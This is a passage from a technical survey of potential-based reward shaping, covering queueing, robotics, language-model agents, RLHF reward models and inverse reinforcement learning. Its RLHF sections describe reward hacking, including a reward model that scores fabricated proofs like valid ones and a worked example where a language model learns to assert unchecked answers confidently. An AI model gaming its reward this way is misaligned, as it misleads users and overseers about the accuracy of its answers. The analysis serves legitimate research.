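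Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, applied Lyapunov shaping to it. Over T steps, the added costs telescope to W(s_{T+1}) − W(s₁). Dividing by T makes the fixed starting value negligible, so

average shaped cost = average task cost + limit of E[W(s_{T+1})]/T

The last term is never negative. It is zero if W stays bounded on average or grows more slowly than time.

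This leads to a short proof of policy invariance. If the expected value of W stays bounded under every optimal policy, shaping adds nothing to the average cost of these policies and can only raise the average cost of the others. The optimal policies therefore remain optimal, and no other policy becomes optimal. The ranking of suboptimal policies may still change, because shaping may penalise some more than others.

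The condition depends on how quickly W grows. If W is the total length of the queues, the average length under an optimal policy must stay finite. If W is the squared length, the average square must stay finite too, which requires very long queues to be rare. Pavse and colleagues note that a wide class of queueing problems meets this requirement. Their theorem allows W to be unbounded, unlike the usual form of the discounted theorem.

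However, an average over infinite time doesn't depend on any finite stretch. A policy that lets the queues grow for a million steps and then clears them can have the same average cost as one that keeps them short from the start. Optimality under this objective therefore doesn't constrain how the agent behaves while it learns.

### Keeping queues short

That early period was the main difficulty in Pavse and colleagues' experiments. In one task, a server chooses one of two queues at each step. A new job joins the first queue with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.1. If the chosen queue has jobs waiting, the server completes one with probability 0.3 in the first queue and 0.8 in the second. A server that chooses at random completes at most 0.15 jobs per step from the first queue, so that queue grows by at least 0.05 jobs per step on average. Because the environment never resets,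 the agent drifts further into unfamiliar states the longer it takes to learn.

The task cost is the total queue length. The agent receives it at every step but learns little from it about its last choice. If 1,000 jobs are waiting, serving one reduces the cost to 999, and a new arrival may cancel even that reduction. The change in W isolates the effect of the latest step. Before any training, Pavse and colleagues measured how strongly each cost discouraged serving an empty queue while jobs waited in the other. On a normalised scale, the estimate was 0.09 with the task cost and 0.25 with either the linear or the squared version of W.

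The agent with the task cost kept making this mistake in about 40% of its actions, while the shaped agent soon stopped. After 100,000 steps, the shaped agent had 20 or fewer jobs waiting with probability 0.95, and the other agent was never in that range.

In the main tests, Pavse and colleagues also took a logarithm of the queue lengths before feeding them to the neural network, which made very long queues look more like short ones. They tested six queueing systems, with 20 runs for each method, and compared the agents with MaxWeight, a strong scheduling rule that uses partial knowledge of the system's probabilities. The agent with neither shaping nor compression was unstable in all six systems. Agents with both outperformed MaxWeight or came very close to it in four. Under one very heavy load, every method was unstable. In a difficult two-queue system, removing either component made performance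 much worse, and compression alone did not stabilise the system.

The choice of W also mattered. Pavse and colleagues raised each queue's length to a power between 1 and 5 and added the results. Their theorem can cover all these powers, but 3 worked reasonably well in every system, while 1 and 5 did well in only two or three. A low power may discourage bad actions too weakly, and a high one makes the costs vary enormously.

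Some of the agents with a power of 1 fell outside the theorem for another reason. The change in total queue length was small compared with the length itself, so Pavse and colleagues replaced the task cost c with −1/(c + 1) in the more random systems. This can change the optimum. A queue that alternates between 0 and 10 jobs has an average length of 5, while a constant queue of 4 has an average of 4. With the replacement, their average costs are about −0.55 and −0.20, so the queue with the longer average has the lower cost.

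They also tested traffic lights at a simulated junction, where the agent chose among four phases to keep total waiting time low. The simulator allows only about 100 cars per lane, so W is always bounded and the growth condition holds automatically. The shaped agents succeeded at medium to very high congestion, whereas the standard agents failed. Unlimited queues are therefore not the only reason agents struggle with a dense but uninformative cost.

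### Claims of invariance below γ = 1

Some papers claim more for Lyapunov shaping than the decomposition allows. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2021) adds the undiscounted change in W to tasks with safety constraints and uncertain transition probabilities. Its theorem states that every optimal policy of the shaped task over a finite number of steps is also optimal in the original task. The proof begins with the potential-based term γW(x′) − W(x) and then sets γ to 1. With γ = 1, the added terms sum to the final W minus the initial W, so the result also requires all attempts to end with the same W.

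For γ below 1, Russel and colleagues assume that the agent spends a finite expected time in each state, and they argue that the value of the endless task approaches the value of the finite one. The two-route example ends after two steps, so it meets this assumption, but at γ = 0.5 Lyapunov shaping still makes the agent switch to the worse route. The penalty (1 − γ)W(x′) remains even when the values of a long task and an endless one converge, so the claim that shaping keeps the original optimum does not hold for discounted tasks in general.

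Another line of work builds the Lyapunov function from the task reward. *A Self-adaptive LSAC-PID Approach based on Lyapunov Reward Shaping for Mobile Robots* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the negated reward, −R(s, a). The paper draws on *Principled reward shaping for reinforcement learning via lyapunov stability theory* (Dong, Tang and Yuan, 2020), which proposed Lyapunov-based shaping for on-policy algorithms, those that learn from the actions of the current policy. Because the reward depends on the action as well as the state, any claim that such a method preserves the optimal policy has to meet the conditions for action-dependent potentials.

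The forward-looking form uses λR(s, a) as the potential, where λ is a positive weight. With λ = 1, shaping removes an action's immediate reward from its value and leaves only what comes later. The agent would therefore ignore immediate rewards unless it added λR(s, a) back before choosing an action. Without this correction, proving that the shaped values satisfy a Bellman equation does not establish invariance.

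Yu and colleagues look backwards instead. Their reward at step t is

R_t + λ(R_t − R_{t−1}/γ)

This form avoids the forward-looking form's problem. From any step onward, the added rewards sum to −λR_{t−1}/γ plus a final term. The agent has already received R_{t−1}, so the first term is the same for every action. In an endless task with bounded rewards, the final term shrinks to zero, and the optimal policies stay the same.

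If an attempt ends after step T, the final term is λγᵀR_T, counting steps from zero and treating the reward before the first step as zero. The last reward therefore counts too much. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a plan that earns 1 and then 0 has an original return of 1, while a plan that earns 0 and then 1 has an original return of 0.9. Shaping changes the first plan's rewards to 2 and then −1.11, for a discounted total of 1. It changes the second plan's rewards to 0 and then 2, for a discounted total of 1.8, so the second plan now ranks higher. To prevent this, the designer would have to subtract the last reward's bonus when the attempt ends.

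Learning from stored experience creates a further problem because the shaped reward depends on the previous step. Suppose that under an early policy the agent usually reached a state after a reward of 0 and went left, while under a later policy it reached the same state after a reward of 1 and went right. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the stored moves right carry a penalty of 1.01 that the moves left do not. An algorithm that receives only the current state may learn that going right causes the penalty. Adding the previous reward to the state would solve the problem, but Yu and colleagues do not include it in their robot's state.

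Yu and colleagues give two theorems for their method, but neither shows that it preserves the original optimum. The first states that a policy converges to the optimum if −R never rises from one step to the next. A policy that earns 0.1 at every step meets this condition even if better policies exist, and an optimal policy can fail it by giving up a reward of 1 on one step to earn 10 on the next. The second theorem shows that repeated improvement leads to the best policy for the shaped reward, but it does not compare that policy with the best one for the original reward.

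They tested the method on a simulated line-following robot, with the learning agent adjusting the settings of a conventional controller. The success rate settled at 89% after 1,058 attempts with shaping, compared with 84% after 1,220 without it. The robot also completed the path in 1,023 steps instead of 1,311. The improvement in learning speed is modest, and the task already had an informative reward at every step. If the original reward is zero until the agent reaches a distant goal, a shaping term built only from that reward is also zero until then, so it cannot help the agent find the goal for the first time.

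## Whether optimum-preserving guidance speeds learning

Policy invariance does not guarantee faster learning. A misleading potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can send the agent searching in the wrong direction first. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, attribute the effect on learning speed to the quality of the heuristic behind the potential and to its scale. Finding a good heuristic and scale takes trial runs, which use up some of the experience the designer hoped to save. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, call the choice of potential an open challenge.

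### Where a speed-up can come from

Littman and colleagues (2022) recommend rewards that create a large action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the others, and that do not require the agent to look far ahead. Potential-based shaping does not change the action gap, so any benefit must come either from helping the agent while its estimates are still inaccurate or from reducing how far ahead it needs to look.

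*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has to walk right and grab a flag. The discount factor is 0.7, and the flag's position has a potential of 0.5. If the agent walks right but never tries to grab the flag, it earns 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on arrival and then −0.15 for every step it stays, which totals −0.35 after discounting. A correct evaluation of this policy therefore gives walking right a value of zero, the same as walking left. The potential helps only while the agent's value estimate includes the gain on arrival but not yet the losses from staying.

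Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, based a theory of shaping on the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must look ahead before the rewards separate good actions from bad ones. On the 20 × 20 grid with a single reward in the far corner, using the optimal value function as the potential shortens the horizon at the start from the whole route of 38 moves to one move. A short horizon lets the agent concentrate on a "critical region", a set of states such that any policy that does well there also does well in the whole task. Laud and DeJong proved that a simple algorithm's learning time grows only polynomially with the size of this region. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the theory on a grid with random outcomes and on a two-legged walking task, and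 shorter horizons led to faster learning in both.

### Ruling out parts of the task

Even the best general-purpose exploration methods may have to visit every state at least once. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of this exploration a rough guess at the optimal values can avoid. The guess Ṽ must satisfy V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state for some factor β of at least 1, so a good guess needs only a small β.

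They modified UCBVI, an algorithm that gives each action an optimistic value by adding a bonus, which shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the action. The guess changes two things:

- The size of the bonus depends on Ṽ instead of H, the number of steps in an attempt. If H is 100 and the agent has tried an action 25 times, the usual bonus is about 100/5 = 20, ignoring constant factors. With a guess of 2, it is about 0.4.
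- No state's estimated value may exceed βṼ(s). Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a maze, β is 3 and the guess is 2 everywhere in the left half. Nothing on the left can then be worth more than 6, so if going right is worth 10, the agent soon stops exploring the left.

Gupta and colleagues measure learning speed by regret, the total return that the agent loses during training compared with an optimal policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T attempts is of the order of

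B log(T/δ) + (regret bound of ordinary UCBVI on the remaining states)

The remaining states are the ones the guess can't rule out. B depends on the task and the quality of the guess but not on T. The first term grows only with the logarithm of T, while the second grows with √T, so in a long training run the loss from exploration depends mainly on the remaining states.

This theorem does not cover potential-based shaping, because the guess enters through bonuses and caps and the agent never receives the shaping reward γṼ(s′) − Ṽ(s). A wrong guess can also do more damage than a wrong potential. If the best route runs through the left half of the maze and is worth 20, a cap of 6 may keep the agent from ever finding it. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe a way to adjust β during training.

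### Trading a long horizon for bias

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a perfect potential need not speed learning. With Φ = V\*, an agent could act on its next reward alone, but a standard algorithm keeps its high discount factor and goes on exploring for long-term effects. Their method, HuRL, lowers the discount factor as well. Given a guess h(s) at the optimal value and a weight λ between 0 and 1, the agent trains with

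reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and discount factor λγ

Setting λ = 1 gives the original task, while at λ = 0 the agent considers only the next step and relies on h for everything after it. A discount factor of γ makes an agent look about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so with γ = 0.99, setting λ = 0.9 shortens the horizon from 100 steps to about 9. This can greatly reduce the amount of data an algorithm needs, which can grow with the square of the horizon or faster.

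But errors in h can then lead the agent to choose wrongly. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can either take 0.5 at once or walk three steps to a reward of 1, which is worth 0.81 after discounting. The two states on the way have true values of 0.9 and 1, but the designer guesses 0.4 for both. The walk appears to be worth 0.36 at λ = 0 and 0.46 at λ = 0.5, so the agent wrongly takes the 0.5. At λ = 0.8 the walk appears to be worth 0.64, so the agent correctly chooses it. With correct guesses, the walk is worth 0.81 at every λ.

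HuRL is closely related to potential-based shaping. Apart from a term that cancels, it gives the agent the usual shaping reward, γh(s′) − h(s), but lowers the agent's discount factor to λγ. This mismatch between the discount factors breaks policy invariance, and HuRL uses it deliberately to speed learning. Westenbroek and colleagues make a similar trade-off to speed learning with Lyapunov functions. HuRL raises λ towards 1 during training, so the agent eventually works on the original task.

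A guess can be useful without being accurate. Cheng and colleagues give an example with a chain of ten states, where a small reward lies close by on the left but the best policy goes right despite a penalty. They used the values of two bad policies as guesses, one that moved at random and one that short-sightedly went for the nearby reward. The random policy collected less reward from the start state, but its values rose and fell along the chain much as the optimal ones do. At λ = 0.5, the agent found the best policy when h was set to the random policy's values, but not when it was set to the short-sighted policy's values.

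### A constant that should not matter

Adding the same number to the potential of every non-final state doesn't change the ranking of policies, but Müller and Kudenko found that it can determine whether training succeeds.

In Q-learning, if all estimates start at Q₀, the first update moves an action's estimate towards R′ + γQ₀, where R′ is the shaped reward. The estimate then rises above those of untried actions only if R′ is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Steps to a higher potential should meet this condition, and steps to a lower one should not. Adding b/(γ − 1) to all non-final potentials raises the reward for every step between non-final states by b, so the designer can choose b to compensate for the starting estimates and for any constant task reward per step.

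Without this match, even the ideal potential can fail to speed learning. On a 25 × 25 grid with Φ = V\*, agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 did not learn the route within 100,000 steps. Starting at −1 made even wrong actions look better than untried ones, while starting at 1 meant the agent had to try every action, possibly many times. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly but took longer to settle.

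Müller and Kudenko then based the potential on the distance to the goal, with γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of −1, 0 or 1. The matching values of b are −0.05, 0 and 0.05, respectively. When the only task reward was 1 at the goal, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting estimate.

When the task reward was −1 per step, matching worked less reliably. With estimates starting at 0, b has to be 1, which lowers every non-final potential by 20. The agent then earns about 20 extra reward on the step into any final state, including the step on which time runs out. Some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier attempt had timed out, so runs either converged very quickly or not at all.

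The constant b also mattered for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. Müller and Kudenko trained ten agents for each setting. In the pole-balancing task, which gives a reward of 1 per step, values of b at or below zero led to faster learning and better policies than no shaping, while positive values left performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and receives −1 per step. With the car's speed as the potential, agents solved the task reliably only when b was 0 or 1, and b = 1 worked best, as the theory predicts.

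A constant can't correct every misleading reward. With γ = 0.99, a step from a state with potential 0.8 has to raise the potential by more than about 0.008 to earn a positive shaping reward. Smaller improvements earn a negative one. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal.

### Robustness more than speed on a humanoid

Much of the early evidence for faster learning came from grids and other small tasks. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated MIT humanoid with ten controlled leg joints to run at commanded speeds. They compared three rewards, with ten training runs for each. The first contained only the task reward and general terms for smoothness and safety. The second added ordinary rewards for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs.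 The third used the same three quantities as potentials instead.

Agents with potentials, ordinary extra rewards, and no extra rewards all reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. Those with potentials learned only slightly faster and scored only slightly higher on the first reward. Their results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.91 for ordinary extra rewards and 2.03 for no extra rewards.

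The larger benefit was that the potentials needed less tuning. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each extra reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. High weights on the ordinary rewards made agents run less well in order to maintain posture, whereas the potentials gave much more consistent results. Ordinary rewards also held the body close to the specified height, averaging 0.596 metres. The average with potentials was 0.639 metres, so the agent was freer to depart from the height the designer had guessed.

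Without extra rewards, the robots tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues suspect that this gait provided stability early in training and then persisted. Both kinds of extra reward corrected it. Guidance can therefore change which gait a robot learns, even when it has little effect on learning speed.

These rewards were only approximately potential-based. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting inside the shaping term made learning unstable, so they set γ to 1 there while the learning algorithm used 0.99. On each step, the agent therefore received an extra 1% of the new state's potential. They acknowledge that this technically gives up policy invariance.

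### Potentials from pretrained models

A designer who can't write down a good potential may be able to get one from a model with general knowledge. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a model picks which of two images of a robot's surroundings is closer to a goal described in a sentence. A second network learns from these choices to give each image a score, which serves as the potential. Entering the goal gives the agent a reward of 1 but takes away its potential, so the program scales the scores to between 0 and 0.9 to keep the net reward positive.

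The experiments covered four tasks with a robot arm at a table and three in a simulated kitchen, with five training runs per method. The potentials improved learning over the sparse reward in all seven tasks, although the models were small and often wrong. In the button-pressing task, only 59% of the model's choices were correct, yet the agents learned faster than with a human-designed dense reward. For opening a drawer and a door, the model did no better than chance, and learning improved only slightly.

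A rival method added the learned scores directly to the task reward. It did about as well as using the scores as potentials in two tasks, but in three others it interfered with learning a good policy. Adding the scores to the reward meant that errors in them could change the goal, rather than only slow learning as they did when the scores served as potentials.

To test the effect of wrong guidance directly, the experimenters replaced the model with a labeller of known accuracy and ran the door task 20 times per setting. Learning improved once at least 60% of the labels were correct. Below 50%, the potential led away from the goal, and agents at first tended to do worse than with the sparse reward alone. Even when every label was wrong, agents learned to open the door and eventually overtook those without shaping, perhaps because the potential made them explore more. This recovery depends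 on whether the underlying algorithm can find the goal despite the guidance. In a task where it can't, a wrong potential could prevent success throughout training.

In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to language models that carry out long tasks in text-based environments, including household tasks in ALFWorld and elementary science experiments in ScienceWorld. For each task, a model turns one successful demonstration into a series of milestones with values rising from 0 to 1. For washing a cup, for example, finding it might be worth 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. A second model, which receives no further training, judges which milestone the agent has reached, and that milestone's value becomes the potential. The second model identified the milestone correctly in 87% of cases in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld.

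Zhao and colleagues compared their method with GRPO, which samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Model trained | ALFWorld, outcome reward only | ALFWorld, with potentials | ScienceWorld, outcome reward only | ScienceWorld, with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 60.5 | 51.6 | 55.4 |
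| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 46.1 |

The method with potentials beat the outcome-only method in all six comparisons, by about 5 percentage points on average. However, the two also assign credit differently. The outcome-only method gives every action in an attempt the same credit, while the method with potentials calculates credit step by step. The comparisons therefore don't isolate the effect of the potentials.

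It also does not test policy invariance, because the shaping reward uses a discount factor of 0.99 while the return discounts each step by about 0.94. At each step, the agent therefore receives an extra reward of about 5% of the potential it reaches. Zhao and colleagues chose this mismatch to reward early and lasting progress, and they state that the result is not the classical policy-invariant construction. The final potential is also not set to zero, so an attempt that fails at a milestone worth 0.8 keeps some credit for getting that far.

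### Giving up exact invariance for speed

Schubert and colleagues require a weaker guarantee because, in many robotics tasks, the designer cares where an object ends up but can tolerate a different route. After some finite time, the optimal policy for the new reward must keep the system inside the region where the original optimal policy would eventually keep it.

Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 per step in a target region and 0 elsewhere, and an optimal agent can reach that region at step t₀ and stay there. The designer may replace the zeros with any rewards up to some Δ < 1. The weaker guarantee holds if the discount factor exceeds Δ^(1/(t₀ − 1)), because an agent that patient always prefers the full reward in the target region to a lower one outside it. With Δ = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.93 for t₀ = 10 and 0.993 for t₀ = 100. If the agent can move to a higher reward at every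 step, the threshold falls to zero.

Schubert and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to push a box across a table. The rewards rose along the path of a rough plan drawn up for a noise-free version of the task. The agent received these rewards either directly or as potentials. The researchers chose a suitable function and scale for each method and trained 40 agents per method. Some agents given direct rewards succeeded consistently after about 300 attempts, while none trained with potentials or without shaping did so after 1,500. Direct rewards also had a large advantage in several other pushing and lifting tasks and with a second learning algorithm.

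The discount factor of 0.9 may explain part of this gap. It reduces a reward 50 steps away to 0.5% of its full value, so once the potentials cancel, little remains to distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Direct rewards don't cancel, so they can guide the agent all the way, but this also makes them more dangerous when the plan is wrong. Schubert and colleagues warn that a globally wrong plan would be useless for exploration and possibly misleading.

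Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) show in *A Reminder of its Brittleness* how rewards derived from language can hinder learning. They collected written instructions for three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and trained a model to reward behaviour that matched them. They added this reward to a strong agent that already had the RND curiosity bonus. They also tested hand-written rules that simulated language rewards with different degrees of error. Higher scores in the table mean faster learning.

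| Language reward added to the curious agent | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Trained model | 0.069 | 16.7% |
| Rule: full matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Rule: partial matches earn half | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rule: partial matches, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the harm to rewards for partly correct behaviour. In one task, the agent was instructed to fetch a key and then walk left to the door. When the reward didn't depend on the order of these steps, the agent kept walking to the locked door without the key, because this earned a reward close to the start.

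The paper argues that language rewards can take a potential-based form and therefore preserve the optimal policy. However, its settings limit the language reward to values between 0 and 1, so the agent apparently never receives a negative reward that cancels earlier gains. The experiment is therefore better evidence about ordinary bonuses than about potential-based rewards. The measured benefit also depended on the baseline. Without a curiosity bonus, the agent always succeeded with perfectly matched language rewards and never without them. With the bonus, the same language rewards brought no significant improvement. In one room, the agent with the bonus jumped off a cliff instead of climbing down the ladder, a route the instructions did not mention.

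## Learned reward models and what the guarantee protects

In the experiments with potentials from pretrained models, a program could compute the task reward, for example by checking whether the door was open. No program can compute a reward for much of what people want from a language model, such as a helpful summary. Developers therefore often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, and use its score as the reward.

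### How comparisons become a reward

When people choose between two responses to the same prompt, the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that their choice depends on the scores r of the responses:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, people should pick A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this constrains only the differences between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit the same choices equally well.

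*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the next stage as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition adds that token to the text. The developers freeze the reward model, which scores only complete responses. A penalty at each token discourages the language model from drifting far from its starting point, but gives no information about how to raise the score. The learned reward is therefore as sparse as the reward in the corner of the grid.

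### Three premises

It is tempting to conclude that developers can safely make this reward dense with a learned potential, because potential-based shaping never changes the optimum. For the conclusion to hold for the true task, three premises must be true:

- The training reward includes the true task reward.
- The developers add the learned signal to that reward and do not put it in its place.
- The addition has the potential-based form, with the agent's own discount factor and a potential of zero at the end.

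Ordinary RLHF fails the first two, because the reward model's score is used in place of a true reward that nobody can compute. Bahrpeyma therefore classes RLHF as reward replacement, to which the invariance results for shaping don't apply. Developers can still add a potential-based shaping term to the learned score. The theorem then holds with the learned score as R, so shaping preserves the policies that are optimal under the reward model, even where the model is wrong.

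These errors can be serious. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the learned reward. For example, a reward model may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. Strong optimisation also pushes the language model towards kinds of responses that were rare in the comparison data, where the scores are least reliable. Adding a potential-based shaping term does not reduce this gap.

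### A wrong potential and a wrong reward

Suppose a language model can answer an arithmetic question in two ways. It can check its working first, which always leads to the right answer, or it can confidently assert an answer, which is right 40% of the time. The true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected rewards are 1 and 0.4.

A reward model trained on the choices of people who like confidence overrates the second way, asserting the answer. It scores a finished response 0.8 if the answer was checked and 0.9 if it was asserted. Halfway through, it scores the checked response 0.2 and the asserted one 0.9. The table shows each way's total undiscounted reward when developers use these scores in different roles. The potential is zero at the start and end.

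| Reward used in training | Check first | Assert confidently |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.4 |
| True reward, halfway scores as potential | 1 | 0.4 |
| True reward, halfway scores as bonus | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Learned reward | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Learned reward, halfway scores as potential | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With the true reward and the wrong potential, asserting earns 0.9 halfway through and loses it at the end. The language model may assert many times before its estimates reflect that loss, but checking remains optimal. With the learned reward, asserting is optimal and would remain so even if the halfway scores were perfect, so further training makes the language model assert more reliably.

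An error in a learned potential can therefore only slow learning, while an error in a learned reward can change which policy is optimal. The halfway scores also change the optimal policy when developers use them as a plain bonus, even if they add that bonus to the true reward.

### What the data leave undetermined

A reward model can also differ from the true reward even if it was learned without error. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of the reward each kind of data determines, given unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the learning algorithm assumes.

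| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | None |
| Exact returns of whole attempts | Shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole attempts | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Behaviour of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often | Any potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results |
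| Behaviour of an expert who uses all the best actions and no others | Any change that leaves the best actions the same |

None of these data determine the rewards for transitions that can never occur, either. Fragments are the most informative because a fragment can be a single move, and comparing it with an empty fragment, which earns nothing, reveals the reward for that move. Whole attempts reveal only total rewards, which shaping can leave unchanged.

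Noise in the comparisons is useful because the frequency of mistakes shows how much two attempts differ in return. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people pick the better attempt 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. If people always picked the better attempt, their choices would reveal only the order of the returns. When outcomes are random, the order is not always enough to find the best policy, because it does not show whether a middling result is worth more than an even chance of the best or the worst. Estimating the differences this way depends heavily on people making mistakes at exactly the assumed rates.

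If a developer uses the learned reward in the environment where the data came from, hidden shaping does no harm.

### When the environment changes

Hidden shaping can mislead an agent in a new environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) studies this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour.

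Suppose going left from S leads to A, which is next to a goal worth 1. Going right leads to B, from which the agent can only return to S. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 1 in A, 0.9 in S and 0.81 in B. An algorithm given only the expert's behaviour may recover a reward that contains these values as a potential. Going left then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and going right earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17. Entering the goal and returning from B both earn 0, so the expert's route is optimal under this reward.

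Now someone swaps the two doors, so that left leads to B and right leads to A. If the algorithm stored the reward by state and action, going left still earns 0 and going right still earns −0.17. An agent trained on this reward does best by walking back and forth between S and B forever, because reaching the goal lowers its total reward by 0.17.

The failure arises because each action's stored reward includes the potential of the state where that action used to lead. If the reward instead depended on the state the agent actually reaches, the shaping term would change with the doors, and the 1999 theorem would hold in the new environment too.

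Skalse and colleagues describe a different weakness of such rewards. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 for both. Rewards of 11 and −9 have the same average, so they fit the expert's behaviour equally well. If the learned reward uses those values and the action always leads to the second state in the new environment, the agent receives −9 instead of 1. They prove that, when the data can't distinguish between rewards with the same average, the expected learned reward could take any value for every action whose transition probabilities have changed.

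Fu and colleagues restrict the learned reward to avoid both problems. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), one network learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, while the agent learns to make its moves indistinguishable from the expert's. The first network contains the function

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

After training, the developer discards h, which has absorbed the shaping, and keeps g as the reward. If training reaches its optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function plus a constant. This result requires that actions have predictable results, that the true reward depends only on the current state, and that the possible moves link the states closely enough.

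They tested the method by learning a reward in one environment and training a new agent on it in another. In a maze whose opening had moved from one side to the other, only agents with a state-only AIRL reward reached the goal consistently. In a second test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Agents with the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl forward on the other two legs, and averaged a score of 130 over five runs. Agents trained on the true reward scored 316, while a policy copied from the original robot scored −59 and did not move forward.

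Restricting the learned reward to depend only on the state lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840. A state-only reward cannot penalize particular actions.

Transitions don't change for a language model that only writes text, because a token always extends the response in the same way. But its prompts may still differ from those used to train its reward model. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format changes.

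### Spreading a response's score over its tokens

Comparisons of whole responses leave open how the score divides among the tokens. Developers can therefore choose a division that makes learning easier.

Chan and colleagues use the reward model itself to divide the final score among tokens. Reward models are usually transformers, networks that compute "attention weights" to set how much each token contributes to the next stage of the calculation. The method, attention-based credit (ABC), averages the weights in the last layer, rescales them to sum to 1 over the response, and gives each token that share of the score. If a four-token response scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the tokens earn 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2. Developers can also spread only part of the score and leave the rest at the end, and the response still earns 2 in total.

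Chan and colleagues argue that the method is a case of potential-based shaping, with the reward handed out so far as the potential. Unlike the potential in the 1999 theorem, this one depends on the final score and the attention weights, and therefore on tokens that the language model has yet to write. It also ends at the response's score instead of zero. The optimum still stays the same, for the simpler reason that every response keeps its total reward when there is no discounting. That total is the reward model's score, so any errors in the score remain.

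The experiments compared three ways of paying out the same total. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | By attention | Evenly over tokens | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 7.21 ± 0.39 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.03 ± 0.13 |
| Single replies in a dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 5.78 ± 0.14 |

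On the film reviews, ABC reached the ordinary method's best level in fewer than half as many steps. On the summaries, the differences are within the margins of error. In the dialogue task, splitting the reward evenly across tokens achieved most of the gain, although it adds no information about which tokens mattered. The even split also kept training stable as the experimenters forced the film reviews to be longer, while more and more runs with the reward at the end collapsed. Some of the benefit therefore comes from giving the reward earlier.

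A higher score from the reward model does not prove that the responses are better. Chan and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another language model picks the better of two responses. The judging model picked the ABC-trained model's response 69% of the time. The researchers warn that faster optimisation could worsen overfitting to the reward model. They saw no sign of this but did not study it fully.

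Attention weights are never negative, so ABC gives every token in a response a reward of the same sign. If a response with a positive score contains a good sentence and a bad one, and the reward model attends to both, ABC rewards both. *SCAR* (2025) objects that attention is only a rough guide to importance, and proposes Shapley values instead. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the score among parts of the text according to how much each part adds to it.

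### Token rewards from probability ratios

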